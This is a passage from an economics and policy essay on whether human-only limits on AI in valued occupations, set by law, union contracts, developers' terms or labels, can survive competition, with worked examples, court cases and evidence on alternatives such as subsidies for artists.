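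People don't always follow norms they approve of, however. In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people whether developers should build AI for five jobs, and whether they themselves would use it. The averages imply that 38 thought developers should build an AI primary-school teacher, the lowest figure for the five jobs, compared with 52 for an AI lawyer and 83 for AI computer support. But 43 said they would use the AI teacher. The difference of five people may be chance, but it is in the expected direction, since a family that thinks AI teachers are a bad idea may still use one if it is free and the alternative is a class of 35.

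People who use AI at work often exclude it from particular tasks rather than whole jobs. For *Morally Repugnant AI?*, Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) asked academics and communications staff which tasks they would give to AI. One academic used it to find the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use AI to extend an existing image but not to create a whole show poster. These personal rules protect the same thing as the strictest human-only laws, but only for workers whose employers let them choose.

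### Developers' terms

The companies that make AI models also restrict what customers may do with them. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its models to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's September 2025 policy, businesses that use its models to serve consumers in fields such as law, health care and insurance must have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches the consumer, and must disclose that they use AI.

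These terms resemble the Illinois law on therapy, but they restrict much less. Some journalists took OpenAI's wording to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but the company's head of health research replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT and said that more than 230 million people a week were asking it about health. The terms restrict a clinic that sells ChatGPT's answers as medical advice, but patients can still ask ChatGPT directly instead of going to the clinic.

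The terms also don't specify how many professionals a business needs, so one lawyer could sign off work that ten used to do. A developer would struggle to learn whether the lawyer had read a document or merely signed it, and neither company seems to publish figures on how many customers comply. The terms mainly protect consumers from bad advice and the developers from lawsuits, and neither company wrote them to protect anyone's job.

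### Labels and platform bans

Customers who want human work must be able to recognise it, and most cannot. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, asked people to distinguish poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, but they rated poems lower when told a machine had written them. Many readers evidently care who wrote a poem and need someone trustworthy to tell them.

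Several organisations have tried to meet that need, or just to exclude AI-generated work. They include the Authors Guild, an association of American writers; iHeartMedia, which owns hundreds of radio stations; Bandcamp, which sells music by independent artists; and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

| Organisation | What it rules out | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
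| Authors Guild, "Human Authored" label (2025) | AI-written text, apart from minor uses such as spelling correction | Authors sign a statement; the Guild owns the trademark |
| iHeartMedia, "Guaranteed Human" (2025) | AI presenters, and songs with synthetic singers posing as people | The company chooses what it broadcasts |
| Bandcamp (2026) | Music that AI made wholly or in substantial part | Listeners report suspicious tracks, and staff may remove them on suspicion |
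| Stack Overflow (2022) | Answers written by generative AI | Volunteer moderators |

iHeartMedia has the easiest rule to keep, since it controls its own output. The Authors Guild relies on honesty. It could sue an author who used the label falsely, but it would first have to prove that AI wrote the book, and a careful author could leave no evidence. Amazon knows more than readers do, because it requires people who self-publish through its Kindle service to tell it about AI-generated text, but it does not pass that on to buyers.

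Stack Overflow relied on moderators' suspicions to enforce its ban on AI-generated posts. In 2023 the company told them to stop suspending users based on AI-detection software and guesswork, because it thought they were punishing too many innocent people. Many moderators went on strike, believing the new instructions made the ban unenforceable. Music may be easier to check. The streaming service Deezer, which labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, said in November 2025 that its software was finding 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, about a third of all uploads. In a survey it commissioned, 97% of listeners could not tell such songs from human ones.

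Even a perfectly reliable label protects only the share of the market that will pay for it. Whoever issues a label also has to decide how much help from AI disqualifies a work. The Authors Guild lets writers use AI for research and brainstorming but not for the text, which is roughly where the academic drew the line for her lectures. A novelist who got her plot from a chatbot could therefore display the Guild's label, although some readers would feel cheated.

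### Hollywood's contracts

Union contracts have produced the most detailed limits on AI without a statute. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won its first AI terms in 2023 from the studios' bargaining body, the AMPTP. Under those terms:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and nothing it produces can reduce a writer's credit.
- A studio must tell a writer if material it gives her came from AI.
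- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require her to.

The contract does not forbid a studio to generate a script with AI, but it removes much of the gain. If an original screenplay cost $100,000 and a rewrite cost $40,000, a studio without the clause could save $60,000 by having AI write a draft and hiring a person to rewrite it. Under the contract, the AI draft does not count when the studio works out the writer's fee, so she gets the full $100,000.

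A screenwriter's right to refuse AI matters more for meaningful work than anything in the therapy or teaching laws. Without such a right, the illustrator could keep her job but no longer do the drawing. A studio can't order a screenwriter to use AI in her own writing, but she may still have to rewrite a draft that the studio generated with it.

Writers won the terms after a 148-day strike, according to DLA Piper (2023). A writer who normally earned $120,000 a year would have lost nearly $49,000 if she found no other work. But the strike was also about pay, staffing and streaming income, so nobody can say how much of that loss to attribute to the AI clause.

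The guild negotiated its next contract without a strike but gained little on AI. Studios must now notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the studio does not have to agree to any. All the 2023 protections remain. Most minimum fees rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three. The guild accepted a four-year term to get more money for its health fund, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026). Studios are expected to contribute $280 million in new money, and members agreed to pay higher premiums. Over 90% of those who voted approved the contract. With health costs rising and fewer jobs available, AI was evidently not their top priority.

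Actors faced a more direct threat, because AI can copy a face and voice. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, which ended a 118-day strike, required studios to get an actor's consent and pay her before using a digital replica of her. For "synthetic performers", which AI creates without copying a particular actor, studios only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. SAG-AFTRA (2023) reported that 78% of voters approved the deal. Many opponents thought the AI terms were too weak.

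The 2026 contract goes further on synthetic performers by requiring a producer to show that one brings "significant additional value" over both a live actor and that actor's digital replica, according to RedShark News (2026). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, but the actor has to consent and the studio has to pay her. A producer who wants an impossible stunt or a younger face can therefore use a replica, and will find it hard to show that a synthetic performer adds anything.

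Whether this works depends on what an arbitrator accepts as value. A synthetic shopkeeper might cost $100 for a scene in which an actor would earn $1,500. If the $1,400 saving counted, the clause would permit most of what the union wants to prevent. The size of the damages matters too, because a studio that owed only the $1,500 for breaking the rule would lose almost nothing by trying. The contract therefore lets the union seek more than the replaced actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that, in the same deal, the studios agreed to pay an extra 1% in pension contributions and the union accepted a four-year term instead of three.

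Consent from one performer does not always satisfy the others. In 2025 the makers of the video game Fortnite used AI to recreate James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader, with his family's agreement. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board because the company had not bargained with the union over work that other voice actors had been doing.

### The dockworkers' automation clause

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts. Its *Master Contract* with the port employers' group, USMX, runs from October 2024 to September 2030. The contract bans "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.

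An employer who wants other new technology has to negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they cannot agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The union can therefore delay a machine for most of a year and win jobs in return, but it cannot always keep the machine out.

An employer who installs technology in breach of these rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, a full-time dockworker earns about $112,000 a year before overtime and benefits, so the fine equals the pay of about 32 workers. An employer that replaced 50 would still save more in wages than it owed in fines. But the contract also gives the union a stronger remedy, since its members can stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the breach.

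About 20,000 dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024, and top pay will rise from $39 an hour to $63, or 62%, over the contract. The strike mainly won higher wages, since the previous contract already banned full automation. In January 2025, after talks had broken down over automation, the union also won a promise of one extra job for each semi-automated crane, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

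The clause protects jobs better than it protects the work. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make part of each movement automatically, and workers finish it over a video feed, sometimes for several cranes at once. The extra workers there will maintain the cranes instead of operating them. This arrangement satisfies the contract's ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction", but it resembles the use of token workers that Indian weavers feared when their government considered loosening the definition of a handloom.

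Employers and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) have fought over automation more than once. In June 2024 the ILA called off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using automatic gates to process lorries without ILA members, as Steel Market Update (2024) reported. In August 2025 the union sued the Virginia Port Authority over automated cranes at Norfolk. The judge accepted that the terminal's operator had installed them without consulting the union, contrary to the contract, according to World Port Development (2026). The authority argued that the operator was the employer and that the authority itself had no duty to recognise the contract. The port won, MGN reported. The body that funds and plans automation may not be one of the firms that signed the contract.

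Dockworkers on the West Coast, who belong to a different union, made the opposite bargain. In 1960 they accepted labour-saving machines in exchange for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Their current contract forbids the union to interfere with employers' right to use such machines. PMA, which represents the employers, stresses this in its *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025). The only fully autonomous cranes in American ports are on the West Coast. The ILA also accepted money in 1960, when an arbitration board made shippers pay between 35 cents and a dollar a ton for containers that other workers had packed. Shippers still pay these royalties, which can add tens of thousands of dollars a year to a dockworker's income at a busy port.

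The East Coast ban lasts only until 2030, and how well it survives cheaper machines depends on competition. In August 2026 the union's president was already urging members to move more containers per hour to counter the threat of automation, according to ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026).

### When a joint limit breaks competition law

A studio that keeps its illustrator loses $50,000 a year to rivals that don't. The studios could solve this by all agreeing to keep their illustrators, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

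The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Competitors can defend a shared rule by showing that it makes the market work better, but not by arguing that customers would be better off without competition.

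An agreement among studios not to use AI looks similar. It would stop them from competing by using a cheaper method, and the reason for it, that illustrators' work has value beyond its price, is an argument against letting competition decide. A professional code that forbade architects to use design software would face the same problem. The studios might do better by arguing that buyers cannot tell human drawings from AI ones and need a common standard, though that argument supports a voluntary label more than a ban.

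A group's agreement to refuse business can also break the law. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs, even though the guild had a real grievance about copying. An agent can safely decide on his own not to represent an AI actress, but if the large agencies agreed that none of them would, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

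Congress exempted unions from competition law in 1914, on the ground that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and strengthened the exemption in 1932. The Supreme Court extended it in 1996 to groups of employers who bargain jointly with a union. Hollywood studios probably could not agree among themselves to restrict synthetic performers, but they could all accept the same restriction in a contract with SAG-AFTRA. Workers may also bargain to keep work they already do. In 1985 the court upheld International Longshoremen's Association rules that reserved the packing and unpacking of certain containers near ports for the union's members. Containerisation would otherwise have moved that work inland.

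A union can lose the exemption by helping businesses shut out their rivals. In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York lost it by joining with local contractors and manufacturers to keep out equipment made elsewhere, even though each side's contract might have been legal by itself. A union that helped established studios drive out a new AI-only competitor could lose the exemption in the same way.

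The bigger limit is that few people have a union to bargain for them. About 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. Many illustrators, novelists and translators are self-employed, and the law usually treats them as small businesses, so it could be illegal for them to jointly refuse to work for publishers that use AI. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that self-employed lawyers broke the law when they stopped taking court-appointed cases until their fees went up. The European Commission, by contrast, said in 2022 that it would not act against collective agreements by people who work alone and have little bargaining power. A freelance illustrator in the United States can still put a human-made label on her drawings, but she would generally need to be an employee to bargain over AI as screenwriters do.

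## Whether limits survive competition

A limit on AI can fail even when every firm would like it to hold. Suppose a town has two therapy clinics, and each sells 10,000 sessions a year. A session with a human therapist costs the clinic $100 and sells for $110, so each clinic makes $100,000 a year. An AI session costs $20. If one clinic switches to AI and charges $90, it takes half of the other's clients and sells 15,000 sessions at a profit of $70 each, or $1,050,000. If both switch, they undercut each other until the price is $28, and each makes $80,000, which is less than before.

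| | Clinic B keeps its therapists | Clinic B switches to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A keeps its therapists | A makes $100,000, B makes $100,000 | A makes $50,000, B makes $1,050,000 |
| Clinic A switches to AI | A makes $1,050,000, B makes $50,000 | A makes $80,000, B makes $80,000 |

Each clinic makes $100,000 if both keep their therapists and $80,000 if both switch, so both prefer the first outcome. But each makes more by switching, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that lost customer spending creates the same dilemma in the version of their model where every task is equally easy to automate. As in their model, a promise to hold back would not change these payoffs.

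Firms that compete for years sometimes hold back for fear of retaliation, but here the threat is too small to deter a clinic from switching. The first clinic to switch gains $950,000 in a year. The price war that follows leaves it $20,000 a year worse off than if no clinic had switched, so it would take more than 47 years to lose what it had gained.

The price war saves clients $82 a session, or $1.64 million a year in total, so the clinics' wish for a truce doesn't justify one. A limit is meant to help the therapists, whose losses are not in the table. A human-only law, or a union clause with a fine of more than $950,000, would stop either clinic from switching to AI.

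### What one firm needs to hold out

A clinic can keep its therapists without any law or agreement if enough clients will pay extra for a person. The condition is:

Extra that clients pay for a human ≥ cost gap + quality gap

The cost gap is the cost of a human session minus the cost of an AI session. The quality gap is how much more the AI's results are worth to the client than the therapist's, and it is negative where the therapist gets better results. Therapists who love the work can narrow the cost gap by accepting lower pay, but only down to their reservation pay.

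Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, use nearly the same condition for American law firms. In their model, a client hires the more expensive firm when the value at stake times the firm's added chance of success, plus the value the client places on the relationship, at least equals the difference in fees. If the expensive firm is two percentage points more likely to succeed on a $1 million contract, and the client values the relationship at $5,000, the firm can charge up to $25,000 more than its rival. If AI helps the rival close half of the two-point gap, the expensive firm can charge only $15,000 more.

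For the clinics, the table shows how much extra a client would have to pay for a human as AI gets cheaper and better.

| Cost of an AI session | Human's results worth $40 more | Equal results | AI's results worth $40 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40 | $80 | $120 |
| $2 | $58 | $98 | $138 |
| $0.20 | $59.80 | $99.80 | $139.80 |

When the cost of AI falls from $20 to $2, the gap between it and a $100 human session grows by $18, which the clinic must recover from each client. A further fall to 20 cents adds $1.80, and all later cuts together can add no more than 20 cents. Improvements in the AI's results have no such limit, and each one adds its full value to the gap the clinic must cover.

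The lowest prices in the table may not be far off. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $20 session would cost $2 after about 11 months and 20 cents after about 22. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of five- to tenfold a year, so each tenfold drop would take 12 to 17 months. Roodman and Bye also find that the fall slows for any one level of ability, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. On all of these estimates, most of the pressure from price would arrive within about three years.

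Therapy sessions differ from test questions, and a company that sells AI therapy also pays for insurance, advertising and staff who step in when a client is in danger. If those cost $15 a session, the company cannot charge less than $15 without losing money, and the cost gap stays under $85.

Cheaper computing can still hurt the human clinic after the cost gap stops growing, because a rival that uses AI can spend the savings on quality. The $20 that buys one AI session today would buy a session next year with a much stronger system, or with one that checks each reply many times. So the price of AI matters mainly at the beginning, but improvements in its quality continue to matter.

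### Whether customers pay extra for a person

The best experiment on whether buyers pay extra for human work found that they did not. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games on its own. Buyers then bid real money to play the games. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for games the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. Games by professional game developers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's.

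Some buyers learned whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.0 cents among these buyers and 6.8 cents among the others, who could not tell the two kinds apart. The difference was not significant. Telling buyers that the money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

That was a weak test of loyalty to human work, because the buyers played each game for about a minute, the designers were strangers, and the human designers also used AI to write the code. People may care more about who hears their confession or looks after their child, and the public's moral objections are strongest in those jobs. But the clinic in the example needs $80 a session when results are equal, and nothing in the experiment suggests that buyers of ordinary products would pay close to that much.

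A firm can also survive by serving the few clients who will pay extra. Zhang and colleagues show that when price-conscious clients leave an expensive firm, those who stay care less about price, so the firm may raise its fees even as it loses work. In 2025 the largest American law firms reported 13% more revenue on almost the same number of billable hours. That fits the theory, although much of the shift of work to cheaper firms began before generative AI. If a fifth of the clinic's clients would pay the extra, it could keep 2,000 of its 10,000 sessions, enough work for perhaps two therapists out of ten.

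### New firms outside the rule

A law can bind both clinics and still fail through leakage, when clients go to firms it does not cover. New York's taxi licences, called medallions, are a well-known case. Only yellow cabs with one of the city's 13,587 medallions could pick up street hails in its busiest areas. Uber and its rivals avoided that rule without breaking it, because their drivers used the city's separate licences for pre-booked cars and a request through an app counted as a booking. The city had 39,700 such cars in 2011, according to citymeetings.nyc's *overview of changes in the taxi and limousine industry* (2025), and more than 100,000 by 2018.

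In March 2014, company-held medallions for wheelchair-accessible cabs had an average price of $1.16 million, according to New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force*. In November 2019, the average for all medallions was $164,518. It fell to a low of $79,106 in May 2021, during the pandemic, according to Daus's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. The price was $115,000 in October 2025, according to AutoMarketplace's *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*.

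Ride-hailing probably does not explain the whole fall in medallion prices. The peak price may have been inflated, since the city set up its task force after reports of financial misconduct by medallion sellers and lenders, according to the NYU Marron Institute's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force*. But the cabs also lost customers, and by September 2019 the average taxi's daily fares had fallen 52%, to $225.

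Daus and Taye report in a presentation on taxi licences that Chicago medallions also fell in price, from $375,000 in 2012 to $256,000 in 2015, after the city let app companies operate without the insurance and licensing requirements that cabs had to meet. Medallion owners sued and lost in 2016. Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court reasoned that a licence to run a coffee shop does not give its holder the right to stop a tea shop from opening.

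New York eventually extended its rules to the newcomers, pausing most new licences for app-based cars in 2018 and setting minimum pay for their drivers in 2019. By then the value of the medallions had collapsed. The median app-based driver has since grossed about $1,100 to $1,400 a week (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2026). Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that yellow-cab drivers still take home only $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax.

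The Illinois law on therapy has a similar gap because it does not cover self-help material. A company could sell a chatbot as a wellness coach and avoid the word "therapy", and the state would have to argue that the conversations were therapy. Workers could end up worse off than cab drivers, who could at least drive for Uber.

### Work moved abroad

Blinder and Krueger (2013) estimated in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* that people in other countries could do about a quarter of American jobs. Drawing is one of these jobs, and South Korean studios have done most of the animation for *The Simpsons* since it began. An American rule that kept AI out of illustration could lead publishers to commission work from studios abroad that use it, since those studios can email them the same kind of file.

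Radiology looked just as easy to move once hospitals could send scans over the internet, and many people expected Indian doctors to read them for a fraction of the American price. Yu and Levy (2010), in *Offshoring Professional Services*, found that very little of this work had gone to India. A doctor who reads an American patient's scan generally needs an American licence, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, does not pay for services performed outside the country. Some American hospitals sent night-time scans to Australia and Switzerland, but American-licensed radiologists read them there.

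Digital work does not always move abroad when it can. Here it stayed because a licensing authority controlled who could sign the report and a large public payer would not pay for a foreign reading. Neither barrier exists where customers pay for themselves and no licence is required. German customers who bought non-prescription medicines from DocMorris in the Netherlands show how quickly people use a foreign supplier when the law lets them.

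### Customers who serve themselves

A rule on what professionals and companies may sell does not stop people from asking a general chatbot for the same help. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of conversations and found that about 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, between 4% and 5% were requests for translation, and about 2% concerned relationships and personal reflection. People were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that 2% came to nearly 50 million messages daily.

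In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The Illinois law restricts those who offer therapy, and the state could hardly punish teenagers for asking a general chatbot for advice.

A government could press the large AI companies to make their chatbots refuse to do work people find meaningful, but this would not affect people who run a model on their own computer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that run on a home graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less.

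The best evidence on how self-service affects a licensed occupation comes from law. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share that plaintiffs filed without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared the trend with the trend for prisoners' petitions in the same districts. They estimated a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to those petitions by 2025, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend.

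Lawyers have not clearly lost that work. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,300 more cases a quarter, an increase of 55%. Cases with a lawyer fell by about 1,000 a quarter, or 3%, and part of that decline began before ChatGPT. Many of the new plaintiffs would probably not have filed otherwise, because they could not afford a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues also find that household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

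AI did not obviously help the people who used it, either. Cohen-Sasson estimates that about 14% of the free-form complaints plaintiffs wrote after ChatGPT's release show signs of AI use. Those complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. This does not show that AI made the cases worse, since people with hopeless cases may be more likely to use it. If chatbots become much better at law, though, lawyers may begin to lose clients who can afford to hire them.

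### Workers who quietly use AI

Professionals themselves have a financial reason to break a limit on AI. Suppose an illustrator charges $600 for a drawing that takes her 12 hours, or $50 an hour. A rival secretly uses AI, finishes in three hours and charges $300, which earns him $100 an hour. If she matches his price and keeps the rule, she earns $25 an hour. Each hidden breach lowers what others can earn while following the rule.

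Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and 57% of the employees admitted hiding their use of AI at work and presenting its output as their own. Like Almog's remote workers, they may have been avoiding disapproval more than breaking a rule.

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested how well a prohibition works. They paid online workers to summarise texts and estimated that about 30% used a language model when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half. Therapists or translators who could lose a licence would probably be more careful than these anonymous, low-paid workers.

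AI-generated pictures are getting harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in December 2026 that American adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A client who wants a human drawing now has to trust the illustrator or ask to watch her draw.

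### What helps a limit last

New York has so far kept out Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in ten other American cities. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits opposition from the mayor, taxi owners and unions. But the city failed to protect its cabs from Uber. Driverless taxis are easier to block partly because they run on the city's streets, where a car with nobody at the wheel is easy to spot. Uber's cars looked like any others, and the company could enter under an existing legal category.

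The limit is under pressure. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying New York State in the first half of 2026, though $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Riders are also giving up some safety. A research team at Hunter College first claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire cars, then retracted the report. The revised version found 62% fewer crashes with injuries (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up*). Political support for the limit can survive that loss for a while, but it has to be won again each year.

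A public payer helps a limit on AI survive because it can refuse to buy what the limit forbids, and patients or parents rarely shop around when the state is paying. A single licensing authority helps because officials can punish licence holders who break the rule. But either one can also end a limit everywhere at once. A teacher who costs $90,000 a year and has 25 pupils costs the state $3,600 per pupil, so a government short of money has more to gain from AI teachers than any single parent does.

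Clients who want a person to do the work enforce that limit themselves, and they tend to do so when mistakes are costly. In the model Zhang and colleagues use, a client bars its lawyers from using AI when the expected loss, which grows with the value at stake, exceeds what AI would save. If AI saves $5,000 on a matter and the client expects to lose 0.1% of the matter's value to AI mistakes, the client bars AI from matters worth more than $5 million. If AI becomes twice as reliable, the threshold rises to $10 million. This protection therefore shrinks as AI improves, unless clients want a person for reasons other than fear of mistakes.

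The table ranks five occupations from the most to the least durable limit. The entries are rough judgements.

| Occupation | Needs physical presence | Public payer | Licensing authority | Breaches visible | Clients want a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching young children | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Most do |
| Dispensing medicines | In part | Often | Yes | Mostly | Few do |
| Therapy | In part | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Many do |
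| Illustration | No | Rarely | No | Rarely | Some do |
| Translation | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Few do |

Limits on AI are most likely to survive competition in teaching, because a school needs an adult in the room whatever the software can do, and any parent would notice if there were none. These limits protect the job as a whole, though, so AI may still take over the teacher's planning.

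Limits on AI are more likely to survive competition in dispensing than in therapy, even though customers care much less about who hands over their medicine. An inspector can check whether a pharmacist is on duty, insurers can refuse to pay unlicensed sellers, and people cannot get prescription medicines from a chatbot. But they can ask a chatbot for advice about medicines, which is probably the part of the work most pharmacists would want to keep.

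Therapy has the most loyal clients after teaching, but a limit on AI would be easy to get around because sessions often take place by video, the conversations are private, and free chatbots are available on any phone. The limit would probably hold for therapy that insurers pay for and fail for much of the help people seek on their own late at night.

A limit on AI in illustration would depend almost entirely on buyers who care, and those buyers can no longer tell whether a person made the work. A limit in translation would be weaker still, since most customers want to know what the text says and don't mind who translated it. Limits would hold much better in some parts of translation. Court interpreters work in front of a judge, and a 2024 American health regulation requires a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical documents. Those niches have the licence, the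 payer or the visibility that ordinary commercial translation lacks.

How well a limit on AI survives competition depends little on how much the work means to people. A limit would protect a pharmacist better than an illustrator, even if the illustrator loves her work more.

### Competition between countries

Governments often say they cannot restrict AI because other countries will not. This argument is much stronger for work that crosses borders than for local work.

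Suppose a country buys 10 million therapy sessions a year at $100 each. AI could provide them equally well for $20, and therapists could earn $60 in other work in the time a session takes. If the country allowed AI, clients would save $80 a session and therapists would lose $40, a net gain of $40. Keeping AI out therefore costs the country $400 million a year, or less if therapists value their work for more than the pay. In an economy of $1 trillion, that is 0.04% of national income. Cheap therapy in other countries does not draw away clients as long as the country enforces the limit at home.

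Translation is different because it can be delivered by email from anywhere. Suppose a country has 10,000 translators, 7,000 of whom work for foreign clients. If it bans AI and its rivals do not, the foreign clients will leave for agencies that charge a fifth as much, and many domestic clients will follow. If the country had allowed AI, perhaps 3,000 translators would have kept work checking AI translations. The ban could therefore leave fewer translators employed than no ban would, and the country would also lose the export business.

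Reserving local services for people causes only a small loss if the reserved occupations are a small part of the economy. Education and health care together make up about 15% of the economy in many rich countries. If AI could save 40% of their cost, reserving all of that work for people would forgo about 6% of national income every year. That loss would come from the rule itself, not foreign competition, and would lead to higher taxes and longer waiting lists at home. The rule would not determine which country builds the strongest AI, though it would leave local companies with less practice at selling AI teaching abroad.

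Italy had something close to a national ban on ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and the company blocked Italian users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools that hide a computer's location much more.

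## Other ways to keep meaningful work available

A government that wants people to keep work they value has options besides banning AI. It can pay for human work, guarantee jobs, let clients insist on being served by a person, give workers a say in how their employers use AI, or shorten the working week. The table gives rough judgements of how these measures compare with a ban.

| Measure | Who pays | Workers it reaches | What clients lose | Under competition |
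|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in an occupation | Clients | Everyone in the occupation, including those who would happily leave | Cheaper or better service | Holds where breaches are visible or the state is the buyer |
| Wage subsidy or artists' income | Taxpayers | Those the budget covers | Little | Holds while the budget lasts |
| Job guarantee | Taxpayers | People who want a job, but not necessarily their old one | Nothing | Holds |
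| Right to ask for a person | Firms, then clients | Those whom clients ask for | Nothing but a higher price | Holds if every firm has the same duty |
| Workers' say over tasks | Firms and their workers | People who already have jobs | Little | Weak if rivals use more AI |
| Shorter hours | Workers or employers | Everyone still needed for some hours | Little | Weak if weekly pay stays the same |

### Paying people to keep working

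Suppose the illustrator would stay for $35,000 a year and AI could do her drawing equally well for $10,000. Under a ban, the studio and its readers pay the $25,000 difference. Under a wage subsidy, taxpayers pay it, and the studio can sell its books as cheaply as a rival that uses AI. If the price of AI fell to $2,000, the subsidy would have to rise to $33,000.

Governments cannot easily tell which jobs depend on the subsidy. Suppose there are 1,000 such illustrators, and 400 would keep their jobs anyway because customers want human drawings. Paying $25,000 for each of the 1,000 costs $25 million and saves 600 jobs, or about $41,700 per job saved.

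Ireland has tested paying artists directly instead of paying their employers. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) describes the pilot, which ran from August 2022 to February 2026. The state paid 2,000 arts workers €325 a week, about €16,900 a year. Officials chose them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and compared them with a control group of about 1,000.

After two years, artists who received a basic income were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group and less time working in other sectors, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. They produced more work and were less likely to suffer from depression and anxiety. The payment had no effect on the price of commissions, so there is no sign that recipients undercut other artists.

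Recipients could have kept their other jobs and saved the money, but on average they cut back on those jobs to spend more time on art. This suggests that the payment reached people who valued making art. Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, praise the trial's rigour and think that paying participants well to complete surveys helped keep almost all of them in the study. They also warn that a lasting scheme may draw more people into art, so later recipients may respond differently.

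The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* summarises a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, which estimated the pilot's net cost at about €72 million and its return at €1.39 for every euro. Nearly €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits is the value the analysts placed on the artists' own wellbeing, while the gain to audiences was €16.9 million. Without the artists' wellbeing, the return would be about 28 cents per euro.

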